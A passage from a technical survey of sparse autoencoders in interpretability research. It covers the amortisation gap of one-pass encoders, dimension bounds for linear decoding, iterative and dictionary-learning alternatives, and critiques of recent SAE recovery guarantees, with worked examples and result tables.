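Take the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−1, −1), with non-negative coefficients and at most two active atoms. The only dependency is d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, which has three positive entries, so every such code is unique. Now compare three activations:

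- (1, 4) = d₁ + 4d₂
- (−3, −4) = d₁ + 4d₃
- (−1, 0) = d₂ + d₃

The third activation lies halfway between the first two, and the value of an affine function at a midpoint is the average of its values at the ends. So if a ReLU encoder's output for d₁ is positive on the first two activations, it is also positive on the third, which doesn't contain d₁, whatever the encoder's weights and offset.

A TopK encoder compares its outputs, so it can select the right pair of atoms. If its outputs for d₁, d₂ and d₃ on the activation (a, b) are a, b and 0, the smallest always belongs to the inactive atom. But the encoder can't also get the coefficients right. The coefficient of d₁ is 1 in d₁ + d₂, d₁ + 2d₂ and d₁ + d₃. An affine output that equals 1 on all three equals 1 everywhere, so it is wrong on 2d₁ + d₂, where the coefficient is 2.

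### The amortisation gap

Amortised inference replaces a separate optimisation for each input with one learned function, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal sparse code for every activation.

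*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder always has an amortisation gap when m exceeds d and two or more atoms can be active, even if the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property. Before the non-linearity, the encoder's m outputs depend on only d numbers, so they lie in a flat d-dimensional slice of the space of codes. The k-sparse codes lie on many k-dimensional planes, which together span all m dimensions. Applying a simple function to each output separately can't map the slice onto all of those planes.

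The theorem covers the set of all k-sparse codes and doesn't give the size or frequency of the errors. It is therefore compatible with earlier proofs, which O'Neill and colleagues discuss, that ReLU autoencoders can recover codes from particular distributions.

### How many dimensions linear decoding needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, measure how many dimensions simple decoding requires. They distinguish the linear representation hypothesis, x = Dz, from linear accessibility, a stronger claim that people often confuse with it. Linear accessibility also requires each coefficient zᵢ to equal an inner product wᵢ·x to within ε, where wᵢ is a fixed direction for that feature.

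Non-linear decoding by L1 minimisation needs only d of order k log(m/k), as given earlier. For linear decoding of coefficients between −1 and 1, Garg and colleagues prove that d of order k² log m is enough and that d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Both methods therefore allow far more features than dimensions, but for a given d, linear decoding allows far fewer active features.

The proof that k² log m is enough uses random atoms with entries ±1/√d and sets wᵢ = dᵢ. The error in a coefficient is then the interference from the other active atoms, which is at most kμ, where μ is the coherence. The error therefore stays below ε if μ is below ε/k. The probability that the inner product of two given atoms exceeds ε/k in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k²), and summing over all pairs gives the bound.

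The lower bound has to allow for encoder directions that differ from the atoms. Call two features i and j an interfering pair if wᵢ·dⱼ or wⱼ·dᵢ exceeds ε/k in absolute value. The proof has three steps:

1. No feature can respond this strongly to 2k others. At least k of those responses would have the same sign, so activating those k features together would cause an error above ε.
2. A theorem by Noga Alon says that a square matrix with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. The matrix of all responses wᵢ·dⱼ has rank at most d. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain an interfering pair.
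3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks, turns "a pair in every group" into a minimum number of pairs overall. There are enough of them that some feature responds strongly to at least 2k others, which contradicts the first step.

Interference depends on the overlap between encoder directions and atoms, not directly on the overlap between atoms. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all atoms share a large common component that the encoder ignores. In one setting, any two atoms have a cosine of about 0.9 and linear decoding still works, although their bound then requires 256 times as many dimensions. For the same dictionary, the coherence theorem guarantees unique codes only for k = 1. High coherence in an SAE's dictionary therefore does not show that a one-pass encoder must fail.

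Adding a bias and a ReLU hardly changes the result. ReLU(w·x + c) is positive exactly when w·x is above −c, so an encoder that detects a feature this way has a threshold on w·x that separates inputs with the feature from those without it. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for this task when features are either 0 or 1. The argument doesn't directly cover TopK, whose threshold changes from input to input, but the coefficients it keeps are still affine functions of the activation.

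### The bounds at the size of an SAE

For m = 4,096 and k = 40, with all the unknown constants set to 1, the formulas give:

| Requirement | Scaling | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for non-linear decoding | k log(m/k) | 185 |
| Necessary for linear decoding | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) | 2,010 |
| Enough for linear decoding | k² log m | 13,300 |

The 768 dimensions of our running example lie between the values in the first two rows. Barin-Pacela and colleagues make the same comparison for a million features with 100 active and get about 920 dimensions for non-linear decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding. A typical language model with 4,096 dimensions would lie between these two numbers.

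These numbers illustrate the scaling but don't prove anything about models of this size. Apart from the constants, the lower bound requires m to exceed 5k³/ε², which is 1.28 million atoms for k = 40 and ε = ½. In the example with a million features, ε would have to exceed 2.2, but no coefficient is larger than 1. Garg and colleagues state the threshold version for any k below √m, but the step that uses Alon's theorem needs m above k²(4k + 1), or about 258,000 atoms for k = 40. For non-linear decoding, the constant has at least been estimated experimentally. On synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues saw recovery change sharply near d = 2k log(m/k), which is about 370 dimensions for our example.

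For linear decoding, a direct calculation avoids the unknown constants. Suppose each wᵢ is scaled so that its response to its own atom is 1. The matrix of responses wᵢ·dⱼ has rank at most 768, so by the averaging argument behind the Welch bound, some row has off-diagonal entries whose squares sum to at least m/d − 1 ≈ 4.33. Let s be the larger, in absolute value, of the sum of the 40 largest positive of these entries and the sum of the 40 most negative. The squares sum to at most s² + 4,094·(s/40)² ≈ 3.56s², so s is at least 1.10.

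If the positive entries give this total, 40 other features at strength 1 produce a stronger response than the feature alone. If the negative entries give it, 39 other features can push the response to an active feature below zero, the value for an empty input. In either case, no threshold separates the codes where the feature is active from those where it is inactive. So for any dictionary, a ReLU encoder of this size must wrongly classify some feature as active or inactive on some code with at most 40 active features.

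### Typical codes

A failure on some code may be rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the support first and then draws the atoms at random, independently of the coefficients. The k interference terms then have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is typically of order √(k/d). Without noise, the inner products of x with all m atoms are within ε of the true coefficients, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

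d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

The number of dimensions required now grows in proportion to k instead of k². For 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active, ε = ½ and a 1% chance of failure, it is about 4,360. The random construction of Garg and colleagues, which has to work for every support, needs about 272,000.

Even the smaller number exceeds the number of atoms, so it doesn't help here, since 4,096 dimensions have room for all 4,096 atoms to be perpendicular. With 768 dimensions, the formula guarantees success for only 7 active atoms. A rough estimate suggests that 40 really is too many for this decoder. If all 40 coefficients are 1, the interference on an inactive atom has a standard deviation of about 0.23. About 58 of the 4,056 inactive atoms would have an inner product above ½, more than the 40 active ones. A learned encoder can do better than plain inner products with the atoms, but it is subject to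 the same kind of interference.

The result also depends on the atoms being random relative to the support. In a trained network, features that often occur together may have related directions, in which case their interference might not cancel.

### Better codes for a dictionary already learned

An SAE can produce bad codes because its encoder is weak or because its dictionary is wrong. To separate these causes, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. A generic dictionary of this shape has spark 9, so the codes are unique. They trained encoders directly on the true codes, so there was no dictionary to learn. A multilayer perceptron, which has extra layers between input and output, overtook the one-pass encoder once it had enough computing power.

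Choi and colleagues ran a similar test at a realistic size, with 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms. They trained SAEs in the usual way, froze the dictionaries and computed new codes with 50 rounds of FISTA. FISTA solves the L1 problem for one sample at a time by repeatedly adjusting the code to reduce reconstruction error and then shrinking its coefficients towards zero. The table shows recovery of the true dictionary and codes when all atoms are equally frequent.

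| True atoms | ReLU dictionary | ReLU codes, before and after | TopK dictionary | TopK codes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833, 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.862, 0.947 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780, 0.962 | 0.810 | 0.611, 0.669 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555, 0.672 | 0.227 | 0.048, 0.048 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157, 0.168 | 0.181 | 0.023, 0.023 |

Most of the error in the codes comes from the encoder when the dictionary is nearly right, and better optimisation removes it. Better optimisation brings almost no improvement if training hasn't found the dictionary, because a coefficient on a wrong atom can't track the right feature.

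This also explains an apparent disagreement with Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who found that running FISTA on an SAE's dictionary didn't meaningfully improve recovery, even when FISTA started from the SAE's own code. The atoms their SAEs had learned pointed in substantially wrong directions, as in the lower rows of the table. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes with a correlation of at least 0.95 for every dictionary size they tried, from 50 to 10,000 atoms.

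Another experiment tested combinations of features that were missing from the training data. Suppose d₂ occurs with d₁ and with d₃, but d₁ and d₃ never occur together in training. An encoder can learn to use d₂ as evidence for d₁, and then fail when d₁ appears with d₃. Per-sample coding in a known dictionary doesn't depend on which combinations appeared in training. With the true dictionary, a simple classifier trained on FISTA's codes correctly identified whether a given feature was strongly active in about 97% of the new combinations.

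### Encoders with several steps

There are intermediate options between one pass and a full optimisation. Nelson and colleagues use an encoder that starts from z = 0 and applies the following update five times:

z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b)).

AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, and S is a learned m × m matrix. The first round is an ordinary one-pass encoder. If b = 0, W = Dᵀ and S = I − DᵀD, where I is the identity matrix, the expression in brackets equals z + Dᵀ(x − Dz). This is the current code plus the encoder's response to the part of x that the code doesn't reconstruct, so in later rounds the atoms already found no longer interfere with the search for the others. S also makes the encoder larger. With 4,096 atoms and 768 dimensions, it has more than five times as many entries as W.

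Nelson and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with those dimensions and k = 40, using independent random atoms or clustered atoms. The scores measure consistency between independently trained models. For the last column, they replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit on the learned dictionary.

| True atoms | Encoder | Dictionary similarity | Support overlap | Support overlap with matching pursuit |
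|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One pass | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Independent | Five steps | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Clustered | One pass | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Clustered | Five steps | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

For independent atoms, the one-pass models learned similar dictionaries but often activated different atoms on the same input. Matching pursuit removed most of this disagreement without changing the dictionaries, so the encoder was the main cause. Training with the five-step encoder also improved the dictionaries, and the reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001.

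An ordinary TopK SAE did much worse, with a dictionary similarity of 0.606 and a support overlap of 0.113. It allows only positive coefficients, whereas the true coefficients had both signs, so it would have needed two atoms for each true atom. But the data had no weak features, which made recovery easier. Each true code consisted of the 40 largest of 4,096 Gaussian draws by absolute value, so every active coefficient had an absolute value of roughly 2.6 or more.

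Vompa's IHT-SAE applies the same idea with fewer learned parameters. It starts from a TopK code and computes each correction from the decoder's dictionary, so it learns only the step sizes instead of a separate matrix S. On synthetic data with 1,024 atoms in 128 dimensions, it recovered supports better than a one-pass TopK encoder.

### Optimising the codes throughout training

If bad codes also lead to bad dictionary updates, it makes sense to optimise the codes during training as well as afterwards. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' version, DL-FISTA, has no encoder and alternates between optimising the codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary.

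On a small problem with 100 atoms in 47 dimensions and 10 active, dictionary learning behaved as the theory would suggest. Its code recovery rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 samples, while more data didn't close the gap for SAEs. But its code recovery fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 atoms, and with 5,000, the learned atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. FISTA still succeeded at these sizes when given the true dictionary, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle.

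They also ran DL-FISTA on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms. Classifiers trained on its codes were more accurate than those trained on a TopK SAE's codes in all eight text-classification tasks, by 1.2 percentage points on average. The DL-FISTA classifiers were also more accurate than classifiers trained on the raw activations in six of the eight tasks. These results show that the method can run at that size and that its codes carry useful information, but they don't test whether the atoms are correct.

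Choi and colleagues report much better results for large dictionaries with a related method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). For each batch of activations, it goes through four steps:

1. Run FISTA to find a non-negative code for each activation under the current dictionary.
2. Keep the atoms that FISTA selected and refit their coefficients without the L1 penalty, which had made them too small.
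3. For each active atom, find the most similar atom that is active on the same input, and add a penalty if their cosine exceeds a set margin. This discourages the dictionary from learning the same atom several times.
4. Hold the codes fixed, update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty, and rescale the atoms to length one.

They tested it in 16 synthetic settings, combining four dictionary sizes with four levels of inequality in how often the atoms occur. An atom's frequency was proportional to 1/rᵝ, where r is its rank, so β = 0 makes all atoms equally frequent and β = 1 gives a long tail of rare ones. Each method made five passes over a million 768-dimensional samples in each setting. The table gives ConSDL's recovery of the dictionary, then of the codes.

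| True atoms | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| 6,144 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| 9,216 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.94, 0.92 |
| 12,288 | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.92, 0.90 |

With 12,288 atoms and β = 1, the best of the six SAE designs they compared scored 0.36 and 0.14. These results show that a larger dictionary doesn't by itself make recovery impossible. But using an iterative encoder isn't enough to ensure recovery. MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit during and after training, scored 0.99 on dictionary recovery with 6,144 equally frequent atoms but only 0.17 with 9,216. Choi and colleagues also tried DL-FISTA but couldn't get stable results in their settings. ConSDL's refitting and similarity penalty may explain the difference, but they tested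 the two separately only on real activations.

In the table's last column, where β = 1, Choi and colleagues' frequency formula makes the six most common atoms active in every sample. Any other atom always occurs together with those six, as "poodle" does with "dog", so the samples and the sparsity of the codes can't determine the dictionary. A high score in this column must therefore come partly from the method's penalties or its starting point. ConSDL also used 103 to 128 atoms per sample in this column, while the formula implies about 50.

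In all 16 settings, the atoms were random directions and occurred independently, so the experiments didn't include features that tend to occur together. These conditions are close to what the recovery theorems assume. ConSDL is also slower than a TopK SAE. With 12,288 atoms on activations from Pythia-160M, training took about 10 times as long per token, and computing codes afterwards took about 22 times as long.

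## Recovery guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Classical guarantees cover algorithms whose updates were designed to make a proof possible, whereas SAEs are trained by ordinary gradient descent on a reconstruction loss. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to prove that SAEs recover the right atoms anyway, or to explain why they don't. Most of the proofs rely on assumptions that are stronger than they look.

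### Perfect reconstruction and the round trip

Song and colleagues argue that two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn essentially the same dictionary if both reconstruct it perfectly. They start from Hillar and Sommer's theorem that a certain list of k-sparse codes determines any dictionary satisfying the spark condition, and add a way to establish that condition without computing the spark.

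They say an SAE has the round-trip property if decoding any k-sparse code z into the activation Dz and then encoding Dz gives back z. The dictionary of an SAE with this property must satisfy the spark condition. Otherwise, two different k-sparse codes, z and z′, would give the same activation, and the encoder couldn't return both because it returns only one code for each activation.

To get the property from training, they assume zero reconstruction error and "reachability", meaning that every k-sparse code is the encoder's output for some training activation x. If z is the code of x, zero error gives Dz = x, so encoding Dz returns z.

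No finite dataset satisfies reachability, because there are infinitely many k-sparse codes. Song and colleagues suggest approximating it with diverse data. But a one-pass TopK encoder can't have the round-trip property when m exceeds d and k is at least 2. Let wᵢ be the encoder's direction for atom dᵢ. On codes with a given support, the encoder must return each coefficient zᵢ whatever the other coefficients are, so wᵢ·dᵢ = 1 and wᵢ·dⱼ = 0 for every other atom dⱼ in the support. Since any two atoms share some support, WD must be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. This is impossible because W has only d columns, so the rank of WD is at most d, which is less than m.

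The same argument rules out perfect reconstruction of Hillar and Sommer's list. By their theorem, an SAE that perfectly reconstructed the list with k-sparse codes would have to return the true codes, up to order and scale. But the list has enough codes on every support to produce the same equations, which have no solution. So no SAE with an overcomplete dictionary and a one-pass encoder can meet the theorem's conditions.

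Perfect reconstruction gives a weaker round-trip property, which holds for the codes that the encoder produces on the training data. This property doesn't imply the spark condition. Suppose a dictionary contains the same atom twice, and the encoder uses one copy on some inputs and the other copy on the rest. Decoding and re-encoding can return every code it produces unchanged, but the dictionary's spark is 2.

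### A small synthetic test

Song and colleagues also tested their claim on data generated from 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time and Gaussian coefficients. They trained SAEs with 16 atoms on 50,000 samples. The TopK SAE reached a dictionary similarity of 0.97 with the true atoms, and the standard SAE, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, reached 0.63. Over five random starts, the similarity between runs followed the similarity to the true atoms and ended at a comparable value.

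There are 560 possible supports, so the theorem they cite requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples, about 19 times as many as they used. The version for random coefficients requires only 4 × 560 = 2,240. Each support occurs about 89 times on average in their 50,000 samples, so the data almost certainly determine the dictionary. At m = 4,096 and k = 40, the random-coefficient version would require about 10⁹⁸ samples, so no language-model SAE can reach the regime in which this test succeeds.

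The standard SAE had the same data, so its failure came from training, not from a lack of uniqueness. Its score is also worse than it looks, since by a rough estimate two unrelated random dictionaries of this shape would score about 0.6 after matching. The TopK result is evidence that training can find a dictionary in a small, well-sampled problem, but the round-trip theorem doesn't explain it, because this SAE couldn't have had zero error on those samples.

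The theorem also assumes that the SAE has the right number of atoms. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 atoms for data with 80, its learned atoms matched the true ones well, but separate runs agreed less. Several learned atoms fitted each true one, and the best-fitting atom varied from run to run.

### One active feature at a time

Extreme sparsity makes the problem much easier. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE with no offsets and no L1 penalty whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, so x̂ = Wᵀσ(Wx), where σ is ReLU or TopK. Cui, Zhang and colleagues assume that the features are non-negative and occur independently, each with probability 1 − S, and that no two atoms have a positive inner product. They prove that, as S approaches 1, W = Dᵀ minimises the reconstruction error and returns the true codes. If the SAE has exactly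 m atoms, this is the only minimum, apart from reordering the atoms.

The proof works because almost every non-zero activation then contains just one feature. If x = zᵢdᵢ and dᵢ has length one, the inner product of x with dᵢ is zᵢ. Its inner products with the other dⱼ are zero or negative, so ReLU sets them to zero.

"Extremely sparse" is meant literally. With 4,096 features, even S = 0.99 leaves about 41 active in a typical activation. The condition on inner products is more restrictive still, because at most 2d vectors in d dimensions can have no positive inner products with one another. In 768 dimensions the limit is 1,536 atoms, so the theorem can't apply to a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, however sparse the codes are.

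Two of their examples show what goes wrong when several features are active. In the first, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the activation keeps only the difference between the coefficients of opposite atoms.

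In the second example, three atoms are 120 degrees apart and the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). The encoder is partly responsible for this error. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) reconstructs the activation exactly and has the two strongest features in the right order, so per-sample sparse coding would have kept information that the SAE lost.

Cui and colleagues also state that W = Dᵀ minimises the error even without extreme sparsity, if the overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons. This can't be right for ReLU and the 120-degree triangle if two features are sometimes active with equal strength. The SAE then reconstructs the activation at half its true length. Making all the weights slightly larger reduces that error in proportion to the change, while the error it adds to single-feature inputs grows only with the square of the change, so a small enough increase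 lowers the total error.

### Solutions with no true features

The uniqueness result also depends on the tied weights. Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights has learned the atoms (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Let its encoder compute

z₁ = (2x₁ + x₂)/3 and z₂ = (x₁ + 2x₂)/3.

For any non-negative x₁ and x₂, this SAE reconstructs (x₁, x₂) exactly, although neither learned atom is parallel to a true one.

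Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study this kind of ambiguity for SAEs with separate weights. When features are rare enough, they approximate the loss by a sum with one term per feature,

Σⱼ Mⱼ ‖dⱼ − D′σ(Wdⱼ)‖²,

where D′ is the learned dictionary and Mⱼ is the probability that feature j occurs alone, times its mean squared strength when it is active. This loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every true atom on its own. They show that some solutions do this without recovering any true feature, including one they found in an experiment with four features.

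The approximation applies only in a narrow range. Its error is at most m²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest squared reconstruction error on any input. If one feature is active on average, the bound equals C and guarantees nothing. The ambiguity also arises because the SAE can use several atoms for an input that contains one feature. In the two-atom example, the wrong dictionary always needs two active atoms to represent a single feature. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would have to find the true atoms to reach zero loss. The result therefore describes an SAE with a looser sparsity limit than the data require.

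### Places where training can stop

Even when the best solution is correct, training may not reach it. If we fix which features activate which SAE neurons, Tang and colleagues' approximate loss is convex in the encoder and in the decoder separately, but not in both together. They look for partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss if the activation pattern stays the same.

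Their example again has the true atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). One neuron responds equally to both and decodes to their average, (½, ½), while the other neuron is dead (it never activates). Changing only this atom or only the codes can't reduce the loss, which is 1, although a perfect solution exists. Tang and colleagues prove that there is a partial minimum like this for every achievable way of dividing the features among the neurons that gives some neuron at least two features. The loss must be positive because a neuron adds multiples of only one direction, so it can't reproduce two different atoms.

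A partial minimum is weaker than a local minimum, since changing the encoder and decoder together may still lower the loss. In this example, we can rotate the encoder and decoder together towards (1, 0) without changing the loss, until the active neuron represents the first feature alone. The remaining obstacle is the dead neuron. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that restarting dead neurons lowered the final loss of an SAE trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, but they didn't test whether the restarted neurons represented correct features.

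They offer a similar explanation for feature absorption, in which a neuron for a general concept stops responding to one special case that has its own neuron. If one neuron can respond to four dog breeds, then for at least one of those breeds, other encoder weights would give it a separate neuron and leave the first neuron responding to the other three. This proves that absorption is possible, but not that training tends to produce it.

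On a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 atoms in 768 dimensions and about 10 active, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A ReLU SAE recovered none, and its best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.205, not far above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions. Feature anchoring, which holds some learned atoms close to known true ones, raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the others to 87.6%. This method requires prior knowledge of some features, which people usually want the SAE to provide.

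### A training method with a recovery proof

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) changes the training method to make recovery provable. It assumes the usual data model, with non-negative k-sparse codes and more features than dimensions. Each SAE neuron uses the same direction w for encoding and decoding, and its activation is φ(w·x + b), where φ is a function such as ReLU. Training adjusts each offset b to keep the neuron active on a suitably small share of inputs, instead of penalising large coefficients.

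Rare activation helps a neuron specialise. Suppose an atom occurs in 1% of inputs and w is slightly aligned with it, so that its presence raises w·x by 1, while interference from other atoms is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1. If the neuron activates whenever w·x exceeds 0, about 1.7% of the inputs that activate it contain the atom. Raising the threshold to 3 increases this share to about 15%. Updates that move w towards the inputs that activate the neuron will then move w towards the atom. This improves the alignment, so a larger share of the inputs that next activate the neuron will contain the atom.

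Chen and colleagues' proof follows this process, starting with an SAE wide enough for some neurons to be well placed by chance. They show that the neurons' inputs are approximately Gaussian and track how their alignment with the features grows. They conclude that the method recovers all the features when the data come from their statistical model, and describe it as the first SAE training algorithm with such a guarantee.

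Unlike the results on minima, this result covers the path training takes from a random start. But it doesn't transfer to L1 or TopK training, which control sparsity differently. It also depends on the statistical model, in which the interference averages out. Group Bias Adaptation, the version run on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, is a modified form of the algorithm analysed.

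### The same dictionary with different codes

All these results aim at the dictionary, which may still leave the codes undetermined. To prove this, Nelson and colleagues place all m atoms in a single k-dimensional subspace. For k = 2, it could contain these four atoms, before rescaling to length one:

e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), a = (1, ½) and b = (½, 1).

Every vector in the plane is a combination of e₁ and e₂, and also of a and b. For example, (3, 3) equals 3e₁ + 3e₂ and 2a + 2b. Given any continuous encoder that uses at most two atoms, we can replace its code for each input with one that uses only e₁ and e₂, or only a and b, without changing the reconstruction. For any non-zero reconstruction, at least one of these replacements activates different atoms from the original encoder. For larger k, the other k − 2 atoms in the code stay fixed and the same exchange happens in one plane.

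The theorem holds for any error tolerance, so better reconstruction can't show which encoder is right. But the dictionary it uses is very unusual. With k = 40, all 4,096 atoms would lie in a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space, and the SAE could reconstruct only data close to that subspace. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that ordinary SAEs have unstable codes.

### Checking only the supports that occur

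Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result, which rules out such cases by using an approximate version of the restricted isometry property. This version covers only combinations of atoms that the SAE produces. Take two independent activations and let U be the set of atoms active in either code. The dictionary D satisfies the approximate property at level δ if, for almost all such pairs, D multiplies the squared length of every vector supported on U by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. This excludes nearly parallel atoms that can appear together in U. Since independent draws can pair any two observed supports, in practice the property still excludes nearly parallel atoms that are both in use.

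Consider two SAEs with the same number of atoms, trained on the same bounded data. The theorem assumes that:

- both satisfy the approximate property at some δ below 1;
- for each atom, two observed supports have only that atom in common;
- on each observed support of size k, the coefficients fill a region of positive volume, with a probability density bounded below;
- the reconstruction error is at most ε for every activation, where ε is below a threshold that depends on the other quantities.

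Then the two dictionaries agree up to order and sign, with an error proportional to ε, and so do the codes.

The proof adapts Hillar and Sommer's argument, which matches supports first and then atoms. It starts with k activations that share a support S in the first SAE and a support T in the second. Because both SAEs reconstruct these activations closely, the span of S lies close to the span of T. The approximate property keeps the spans of different supports well apart, so the match between S and T is stable. If two supports in the first SAE share only atom i, their matches in the second SAE share exactly one atom, and that atom is the match for i. The difference between two matched codes is supported on the union of two observed supports, so by the approximate property a small reconstruction error implies a small difference between the codes.

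Nelson and colleagues found a gap in the first step when they formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They had originally assumed only that each support S had k well-spread codes. But the second SAE might encode those k activations with different supports, and then they don't identify a single T. The revised assumption about volume fixes this. The second SAE has at most C(m,k) supports, so at least one of them must receive at least 1/C(m,k) of the region's volume, and any part of the region with positive volume contains k codes that span all k dimensions. The Lean proof covers the geometric argument, but the derivation of its diversity condition from the probability assumption has only a written proof.

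The repair has a large cost in the constants. Let ζ be the smallest singular value of the k × k matrix of chosen codes, which measures how well they spread in all directions. The theorem requires

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

For k = 40 and δ = 0.75, the tolerance is about a thousandth of ζ. The proof guarantees only a tiny ζ, because the second SAE might divide each support's activations among all C(m,k) possible supports. The permitted error under the paper's formula is therefore below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ times the length of the largest activation. The paper's best synthetic SAE had a typical error of about 0.03 on activations of length one.

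If the second SAE used only a few supports for each support of the first, ζ could be far larger. As with the sample counts for uniqueness, most of the difficulty comes from allowing for a worst-case alternative. So the theorem gives useful conditions, but we can't use its numerical bound to certify a trained SAE.

The approximate property is also easier to measure on average than in the form the theorem requires. Nelson and colleagues take the 2k atoms with the largest encoder outputs for an input and compute the mean squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of DᵤᵀDᵤ, where Dᵤ contains just those atoms. They measured 0.11 to 0.18 on Pythia-160M. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the mean squared deviation is about 79/768 ≈ 0.10, close to the values they report for synthetic data with independent atoms. For the same random atoms, δ is much larger, about 0.75, because it depends on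 the extreme eigenvalues.

The theorem is about consistency, but its proof would also give recovery if the true dictionary and codes replaced the first SAE. They would need to have the same number of atoms and meet the same assumptions, which nobody can check for a real network.

### Known features that SAEs miss

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on a much more overcomplete problem than Song and colleagues did. They drew 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per sample and positive coefficients. The SAEs had the correct number of atoms and the correct average sparsity. Besides TopK, they tested three designs that control sparsity less rigidly:

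- BatchTopK, which keeps the largest outputs across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more atoms than others;
- JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each atom;
- Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

When all atoms were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features in every sample, which allows fewer other solutions.

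Song and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues both assume near-zero reconstruction error, which doesn't hold in the three failures. About a third of the variance remained unexplained, and with so many more atoms than dimensions, even wrong atoms can explain the other two thirds. By a rough estimate, matching pursuit with 20 atoms from an unrelated random dictionary of this size would explain about 90% of the variance. The spark condition doesn't account for the failures, since a generic dictionary of this shape has spark 101, which guarantees unique codes for up to 50 active atoms.

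TopK's near-perfect score applies only to the atoms, because Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure code recovery. With 20 of 3,200 atoms active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experimental estimate for non-linear decoding suggests that recovering the codes reliably would take about 200 dimensions, twice as many as the data had.

In the second setting, the atoms' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000, with equal numbers of atoms in each tenfold range. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, while the other designs recovered 7–9%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, and they mainly found the most frequent atoms. If TopK had recovered atoms strictly in order of frequency, it would have found only those that appeared in at least about 1 in 1,100 samples.

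This failure breaks the assumption that supports are uniformly random, or at least that every atom has enough well-spread examples. It also shows why minimizing the training loss can leave most of the dictionary unlearned. Atoms that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples make up 58% of the dictionary but only about 1.6% of all activations, so an SAE can miss all of them and lose very little reconstruction accuracy. With unlimited data, the rare atoms might still be identifiable in principle, but when 29% of the variance is unexplained, reducing other errors lowers the loss more.

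Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality could detect a wrong dictionary on real activations, where the true atoms are unknown. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with some of the SAE's parameters frozen at or kept near their random starting values. One version froze all the atoms' directions and trained only the encoder and offsets. Another trained the atoms but kept each one's cosine with its starting direction at 0.8 or more. A third froze the encoder's directions.

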